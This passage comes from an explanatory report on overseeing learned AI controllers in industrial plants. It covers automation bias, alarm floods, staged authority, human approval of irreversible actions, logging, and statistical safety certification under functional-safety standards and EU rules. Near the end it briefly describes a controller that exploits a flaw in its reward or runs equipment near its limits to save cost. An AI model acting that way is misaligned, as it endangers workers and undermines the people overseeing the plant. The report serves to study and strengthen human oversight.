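Taking over is difficult too. Manual skills fade without use, so a former expert may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency has had no such preparation, and the emergency probably calls for unusual actions.

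Judging an optimiser's decisions is harder still, because owners install it to weigh more factors than a person can, and to do so faster. Bainbridge calls checking such a system an "impossible task". A person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. In the Trane trials, an operator who looked only at the main temperature sensor would have accepted the 47 °F setpoint, which depended on a calibration error.

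### Alarm floods and AI advice

A serious fault often sets off many alarms at once. Alarm specialists call more than about ten alarms in ten minutes a flood. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares a recommended average of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 on an ordinary day and 8,500 during one incident.

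At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. That is one every 2.4 seconds. The accident did not involve AI, but a learned controller that disturbs several parts of a plant at once could cause a similar flood of alarms.

AI can also advise the operator during a fault. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed results from 87. One group had a basic alarm system, and a second had one that filtered out less critical alarms. A third had the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both of these plus an AI system that detected the fault early and suggested steps to recover.

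In two simpler faults, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures, and had fewer alarms. In the third fault, participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating during an alarm flood. The AI group acknowledged more alarms, but its error rate was not significantly different. Participants made fewer errors in the flood when alarms were filtered. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times in 100 if filtering had no effect, which is modest evidence in a study with dozens of comparisons. With only 21 to 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit from the AI.

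The scenarios were all plant faults, so the experiment doesn't show what operators do when the AI is wrong. The main worry in that case is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

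Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures don't carry over directly to a working hospital or a control room.

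*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, finds much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did realistic tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found a strong bias used online workers who had little reason to be careful. Control-room operators have more at stake, but they also see far more correct suggestions than wrong ones.

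In flight-simulator studies that *Check the box!* reviews, adding a second crew member did not reduce automation bias. Making people responsible for the result did reduce it, and people performed better when researchers warned them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Explanations from the AI may not help much either. In a study of nurses described in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, the explanations had little effect compared with the AI's recommendation, which appeared as a solid red bar.

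### Giving a controller authority in stages

Since people can't check every decision, owners need good reasons to trust a controller before they let it act alone. Google and ENEOS both moved from advice to direct control, and a cautious version of that path has four stages. For the water tank, they could be:

1. The controller runs in shadow mode, calculating setpoints without sending them. Engineers investigate any large difference from what the operators chose.
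2. The controller advises, and operators decide whether to enter each setpoint. When they refuse one, they record why.
3. The controller sets the level itself, but only between 1.9 and 2.1 metres. The float switch at 2.8 metres stays as it was.
4. Engineers widen the range one limit at a time, checking after each change how often the float switch has to act.

Each stage can reveal problems that the one before it can't. Shadow mode exposes absurd commands, but it doesn't show how the tank would respond to the controller's choices. The advice stage does, and the operators' refusals may reveal hazards that nobody had listed. This stage becomes less useful as operators get used to good suggestions and stop checking them. A simulator is a better place than a live plant to keep them alert with deliberately wrong suggestions. In a live plant this would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting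 the system, as Bainbridge warns of artificial computer failures.

Some plants are still at this stage. TotalEnergies has piloted an AI operations assistant in the control room of a refinery unit in Port Arthur, Texas, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026).

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, recommends starting on test equipment separate from the plant. Shah's *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* (2026) recommends a limited pilot with an accountable owner, expanded only after the team has evaluated the results. Shah writes about AI agents that connect safety reports and inspections, but the advice suits an AI controller at least as well.

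Owners should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before the current one begins. The conditions should account for the season, since three quiet months in summer are little evidence that the system can handle winter demand. Owners should also set conditions for moving back, because savings are hard to give up once a manager has budgeted for them.

### Which actions need a person's approval?

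The two properties of an action that matter most for oversight are whether anyone can undo it and how much time there is to do so. The table applies these properties to examples from earlier sections.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Time to respond | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the tank's setpoint by 5 cm | Yes | Hours | Controller acts; people review a daily summary |
| Open the tank's inlet fully | Until it overflows | About 3 minutes | Safety filter, with the float switch as backup |
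| Let the glass furnace go cold | No | Hours | A person approves it beforehand |
| Release a crane's load | No | None | A person approves it; an interlock blocks release in mid-air |
| Switch off the reactor's cooling | For 7.2 minutes | Too short | Controller has no access to this command |

If only two of the 288 daily decisions cannot be undone, a person can spend 20 minutes reviewing each of those two, for a total of 40 minutes a day. Each gets ten times as much review time as in the two-minute scheme, and the total review time is less than a tenth as long.

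Engineers should decide which commands are reversible, because a controller with a wrong model of the plant may also be wrong about what can be undone. Any command they haven't classified should need a person's approval. They also have to limit the total change over time, not just the size of each step. A controller that lowers the furnace temperature by 2 °C every five minutes makes only small changes, but it cools the glass by 24 °C an hour.

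The person who approves an action needs a second source of information, such as a separate instrument or a colleague on the spot. Otherwise a faulty sensor can mislead both the controller and the approver. An approval should also expire, since the plant may change before the controller acts. If nobody answers a request, the usual default is to do nothing. That default is wrong for a process such as the furnace, where waiting can cause the damage, so engineers have to choose the default for each case.

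Some permanent actions have to happen quickly. Injecting a chemical that stops a runaway reaction ruins the batch, but waiting for approval could destroy the reactor. People should therefore approve the conditions for injection in advance and let the safety instrumented system act when they are met. Bainbridge likewise argues that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

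### Logs, rollbacks and practice

CISA advises plants to log an AI system's inputs and outputs, with timestamps, under an identity distinct from any human user or ordinary machine. Without a distinct identity, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a person or the controller closed a valve. The log also needs to include the model's version and objective, which would have answered several questions that accident records leave open.

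Plants should also keep a backup of a version of the AI system that is known to work. Restoring it won't undo physical effects such as spilled water, and its predictions may be wrong if the plant has changed since it was last used, for example because technicians have recalibrated a sensor. The fallback should therefore also include a conventional controller or manual operation.

Chemical plants already have a procedure called management of change for reviewing modifications before they take effect. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists an unassessed plant modification among the failings there. A new model, sensor or objective for a learned controller can matter as much as a new pipe.

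Having people fully review every retrained version of a controller is difficult if it is retrained daily, because that would require 365 reviews a year. A workable compromise is to approve routine retraining on new data automatically if the controller's decisions in a fixed set of test situations stay within agreed bounds. People would still need to review any change to the objective, the limits, the sensors or the network's design. They would also need to review the automatic tests occasionally, since a plant can change in ways the tests don't cover.

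People also have to remain able to run the plant themselves. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Half an hour in an eight-hour shift would cut the controller's running time by about 6 per cent, and perhaps its savings by a similar share. Bridges suggests that each operator may need to practise the response to each critical alarm once a year. A plant with 20 operators and 30 such alarms would then need 600 drills a year. This workload is a reason to rely on operators for fewer alarms and automate the response to the rest.

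A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching operators general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. She also points out that operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in.

### What the December 2025 guidance leaves to owners

The guidance from CISA and its partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK covers operational technology in critical infrastructure. It states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning protection against physical harm from the process. It advises owners to first ask whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should ensure that every process using it can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Their safety procedures should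 cover the new ways the system can fail and how to bypass it.

The agencies warn against using large language models for safety decisions because they can produce plausible but false information. They say language models are typically used in business networks, and predictive models in the layers closer to the machines. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to build in points where people can intervene.

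All of this guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how long an operator must have to respond, which actions need approval or how poorly a controller must perform before the plant stops using it. In its summary, NSA (2025) asks for a human in the loop for "critical decisions", which leaves owners to decide what is critical. The same numerical requirements would make little sense for both a reactor and a warehouse, but without any, an owner could claim that an operator who approves 288 decisions a day is a human in the loop.

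The agencies also acknowledge that current international standards for AI mostly concern office computing and that it is an open question whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

### Should there be a person in every loop?

Supporters of human approval want somebody to be responsible for each action, and the flight-simulator results suggest that responsibility makes people more careful. Operators also know things that no sensor records, such as when a contractor is working on the roof or a pump sounds wrong. Bridges values their ability to recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, which can be valuable when a process is expensive to stop. Making decisions regularly also keeps operators in practice.

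Critics reply that approval causes delay, and that people asked to approve hundreds of good decisions will soon approve bad ones. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) warns that an overseer who defers to a flawed AI can amplify its errors. People who distrust algorithms can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct recommendation. A person who had no realistic chance to prevent an accident may still take the blame. In the Uber crash, the operator had failed to watch the road, but the company had designed a system that depended on a person doing what Bainbridge had called humanly impossible 35 years earlier.

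The critics of human approval have the better case when decisions are fast or frequent, because people have no time to review them properly. When an action is rare and permanent and there are hours to decide, the delay does little harm and an operator's local knowledge may prevent a disaster. Accountability doesn't require a person to approve every action. The manager who sets the controller's limits can answer for them, and has far more time to think than an operator responding to an alarm.

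Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the approver has enough time and information to judge the proposed action and is free to refuse it. If operators have approved 5,000 proposals and refused none, the controller may be excellent, or the operators may not be checking. The company can help find out which by including some dangerous proposals in simulator sessions. If operators approve those too, the company should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and stop holding them responsible for decisions they had no real chance to judge.

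## How much evidence shows that a learned controller is safe enough?

By 2026, the AI controller at ENEOS Materials had run for more than four years without a problem related to its model. That is a long record for a learned controller, but far too short to show that dangerous failures are as rare as functional safety standards require.

### Functional safety and integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The IEC, which publishes the main functional safety standard, IEC 61508, gives the example of a sensor that switches off an electric motor before it overheats (IEC, 2004). Heat-resistant insulation could also protect the motor, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't have to respond to anything.

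Engineers have to specify both what a safety function does and how reliably it must work. In another of IEC's examples, a hinged cover protects people from a rotating blade. Lifting the cover by five millimetres must cut the motor's power and stop the blade within a second. The reliability this needs depends on how badly the blade could hurt someone and how often people lift the cover. IEC's example sets it at safety integrity level 2, or SIL 2, on a scale from one to four. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, lists the failure rates that the standard permits:

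| Level | Failures on demand | Dangerous failures per hour of operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column is for functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year, such as the tank's float switch. The last column is for functions that work often or all the time, such as one that limits a robot's speed. Higher levels also require more rigorous engineering, so a low measured failure rate alone isn't enough to claim a higher level.

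Most learned controllers are not safety functions, so they don't need an integrity level. The levels matter when an owner wants to rely on a controller to prevent accidents, or to remove a safeguard because the controller seems reliable.

### Why testing alone takes centuries

Suppose an owner wants to show that a controller fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, which is the least demanding rate for SIL 2 in continuous use. If failures occur at a constant average rate, then

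chance of no failures = e^(−rate × hours)

A controller that fails once in a million hours on average has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million-hour test without a failure. For 95 per cent confidence, the test has to be long enough that such a controller would pass only 5 per cent of the time:

hours needed = −ln(0.05) ÷ rate ≈ 3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3 million

A year has 8,760 hours, so a single plant would have to run for about 342 years without a dangerous failure. If one failure occurred, the total would rise to about 541 years. SIL 3 would take ten times as long as SIL 2.

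By the same formula, four years without a failure support only the claim that failures happen less often than once every 16 months. The ENEOS controller may be much safer than that, but its record is too short to show it. For ordinary control systems, HSE allows no claim better than one dangerous failure in about 11 years, and demonstrating even that rate would take 34 years without a failure.

A hundred plants could collect three million hours in under three and a half years. But those hours can be combined only if every plant runs the same model in similar conditions, and controllers trained on each plant's own data are different models.

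Functions that act only on demand are easier to test because engineers can create the demands. Showing with 95% confidence that a float switch fails less than once in 100 demands takes 299 successes in a row, which is tedious but possible. But the artificial demands have to resemble real ones, because a learned person detector could recognise 299 upright volunteers and still miss a worker bending down under a forklift.

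### Updates and changed conditions

The hotel controller described earlier is designed to retrain every night, so no version would run for more than a day. Twenty-four hours without a failure show only that failures happen less than once every eight hours. The owner can count the hours of earlier versions only by assuming that the new version is at least as safe as they were, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

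Retesting only what has changed is also hard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which adopts the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, explains why. Engineers can usually test the protection against each hazard separately in ordinary software, but in a neural network, training data added to deal with one hazard may also alter how the model handles the others.

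The evidence becomes weaker when conditions change, even if the model stays the same. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but a learned controller's mistakes usually depend on the situation. If a cooling controller fails whenever the outdoor temperature exceeds 42 °C, no amount of operation in cooler weather will reveal the problem.

### What can replace waiting?

A thousand simulators running at 100 times real speed cover three million hours in 30 hours, and they can try situations too dangerous to stage in a real plant. But these hours are evidence only about the simulated plant. If the simulator leaves out a fault that causes a dangerous failure once every 100,000 hours, the simulated record can be perfect while the real rate is ten times the target. The Bureau of Indian Standards text therefore calls for validating the simulator itself, partly by comparing it with physical tests.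 The Darmstadt heating network illustrates the need for this, because its policy did much worse on the real network than in simulation.

Engineers can also search for combinations of sensor noise, delays and faults that make the controller fail. This finds problems much faster than sampling hours of ordinary operation. A failure found this way proves that the controller can fail, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret because it may have missed the conditions that cause failures. Engineers also can't estimate a failure rate from a list of failures unless they know how often those conditions occur.

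Formal proof works best on small systems. IEC describes low-complexity systems, such as limit switches that cut a motor's power, in which engineers know every way each part can fail and can work out exactly what happens when it does. Engineers can analyze the tank's float switch this way, but not a large neural network.

A dependable safeguard also reduces how much the owner has to prove about the controller. Suppose the float switch fails on at most 1 demand in 100, and the target is still less than one accident in a million hours. The controller must then cause less than one demand on the switch per 10,000 hours. Showing this takes 30,000 hours without a demand, or about 3.4 years instead of 342. Four years of operation like those at ENEOS would be enough if the switch never had to act in that time. The shorter test is not enough if the switch and the controller can fail for the same reason,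 and it covers only overflow, the one hazard the switch detects.

### Certifying a policy with DEPLOY-RL

Jang and colleagues take a statistical approach. Their method, DEPLOY-RL, helps an owner decide whether to use a policy that has already been trained. The owner first specifies the conditions the policy must handle, which the paper calls the deployment contract. In the experiments, 70 per cent of these conditions were normal and 30 per cent were stressful, with problems such as noisy sensors, delays and drift. The method then has four steps:

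1. Score the policy in simulated runs. It loses points for breaking limits, for severe worst cases and for slow recovery. A run that scores below 0.8 out of 1 counts as a failure.
2. Search for the boundary between conditions in which the policy passes and those in which it fails. A statistical model predicts the score in untested conditions. The software chooses the next run where the prediction is close to 0.8, where it is uncertain, and where the conditions are likely under the contract.
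3. Estimate how often the policy would fail under the contract. A neural network makes the estimate from the search results, and the software adds a conformal margin based on the network's errors on 500 other policies.
4. Approve the policy if the estimate plus the margin is at most 5 per cent, and reject it if the estimate alone is above 5 per cent. Otherwise abstain, which leaves a conventional controller in charge.

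For example, with a margin of two percentage points, a policy with an estimated failure rate of 2 per cent would be approved, one at 4 per cent would lead to an abstention, and one at 8 per cent would be rejected.

The search needs fewer simulated runs because runs far from the boundary add little information. A policy that easily copes with a one-minute delay will probably cope with a half-minute delay. DEPLOY-RL needed 152 runs per search, compared with 185 to 320 for the other methods tested.

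On a simulated paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, 4.4 per cent of the policies that DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative. DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision in 88.6 per cent of cases. Removing its option to abstain had the largest effect, raising the unsafe share to 16.4 per cent.

The method's formal guarantee is looser than these results. It allows up to a 10 per cent chance that a submitted policy is both unsafe and approved. If the method approved only half of the submitted policies, up to one in five approved policies could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee.

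The guarantee also assumes that the new policy comes from the same process as the 500 used for calibration. An owner who trains 20 policies and submits the one that looks best, as most owners naturally would, breaks that assumption. The test scenarios must be separate from those used in the search, and the contract must match the real plant. When conditions differed from the contract by 30 per cent, the unsafe share rose to 19.4 per cent. Regular recalibration brought it down to 9.2 per cent.

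DEPLOY-RL's standard for "safe" is much less strict than an integrity level. An approved policy may fail in up to 5 per cent of runs. Each run on the paper machine lasts eight hours, so that allows an average of one failure every 160 hours, over 6,000 times the rate in the SIL 2 example. The comparison is rough, because a failure here may only mean paper of the wrong weight or moisture, and the tests include more stress than most plants would see. Still, approval means only that a policy is worth trying with the old controller and the safeguards in place, not that it could replace a safeguard. Jang and colleagues call the method a gate and recommend combining it with shadow mode and checks of the simulator.

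### What the rules require

TR 5469 is the main international guidance on AI in safety functions, but Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* notes that it is not mandatory. The guidance sorts AI into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough to verify Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III when the guidance came out in 2024. Complex neural networks are more likely to fall into Class II or III.

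The report also classifies AI by how it is used. An AI system that affects how often a safety system has to act belongs to Usage Level C, even if it has no safety function of its own. An optimiser that keeps the tank fuller to save on electricity would be at this level. In the report's example scheme, Level C AI may learn only during development. Only AI at Level D, which has no effect on safety functions, may learn during operation. Under that scheme, the owner of a controller that retrains every night would have to show that it can't put extra demands on the safeguards.

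A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. The first part sets requirements, including some for the use of AI within safety functions, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation. The revision made the functional safety requirements more explicit. These requirements apply to functions such as stopping, whether a learned policy or a fixed program moves the arm.

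The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It has a specific rule for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machines with such systems built in. An outside body must assess whether these products meet the requirements, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. This rule would probably cover a robot's learned person detector, but it would not cover a planner that only chooses which crate to fetch.

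The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether the term covers a model that stops learning before it is sold. Cristal Standards (2025), a company blog, argues that it does, because the model's behaviour evolved during training. This is one company's reading, so a manufacturer with a fixed model still needs an answer from the authorities.

The EU's AI Act was due to impose further duties on high-risk systems from August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties, most of which will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

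| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of learned safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as safety components in water and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

For up to 18 months, outside bodies may therefore have to assess learned safety components without the full AI requirements in place. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act, once those are available.

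The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI intended only for automation or for optimising performance does not have a safety function, but it can still count as a safety component if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. A controller that exploits a flaw in its reward, or that runs a tank close to its limit because that is cheaper, is working as built. It is debatable whether that is a malfunction, so the definition could exclude some of the failures that matter most for learned controllers.

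### Should learned models perform safety functions?

One view is that learned models should stay out of safety functions altogether. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners takes this position on large language models. Testing a learned controller for 342 years is impractical, and the faster methods all depend on a simulator or on assumptions about future conditions. These problems, most of which a float switch avoids, are a reason to apply the same position to other learned models.

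The opposing view is that a learned model can perform a safety function if its task is narrow and the evidence is good. Conventional safeguards detect only what their sensors measure. A camera with a model trained to recognize people might have detected the worker under the forklift's raised forks in 2015, or the contractor inside the machine in Goseong. Excluding learned models from safety functions would give up that protection.

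But allowing learned detectors risks accidents like the Uber crash in Tempe, in which learned perception failed first. A detector can pass every test and still miss a person in an unusual posture. Owners may also take more risks because they trust the detector. If it prevents nine out of ten accidents, but the owner then removes a fence and people are in the robot's path 20 times as often, accidents would double.

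The optimiser that wears down its safeguards sits outside the safety functions, so neither banning learned models from those functions nor testing learned safety components addresses it.

For now, a learned detector is best used in addition to conventional protection. It could stop a robot but never restart one or override another safeguard, and the owner would keep the fence and the lock-off procedure. Its mistakes would then mostly result in lost production time, as long as stopping is safe for that machine. The owner would also collect a record of people detected and missed during normal operation, which is better evidence than a test with 299 volunteers standing upright.
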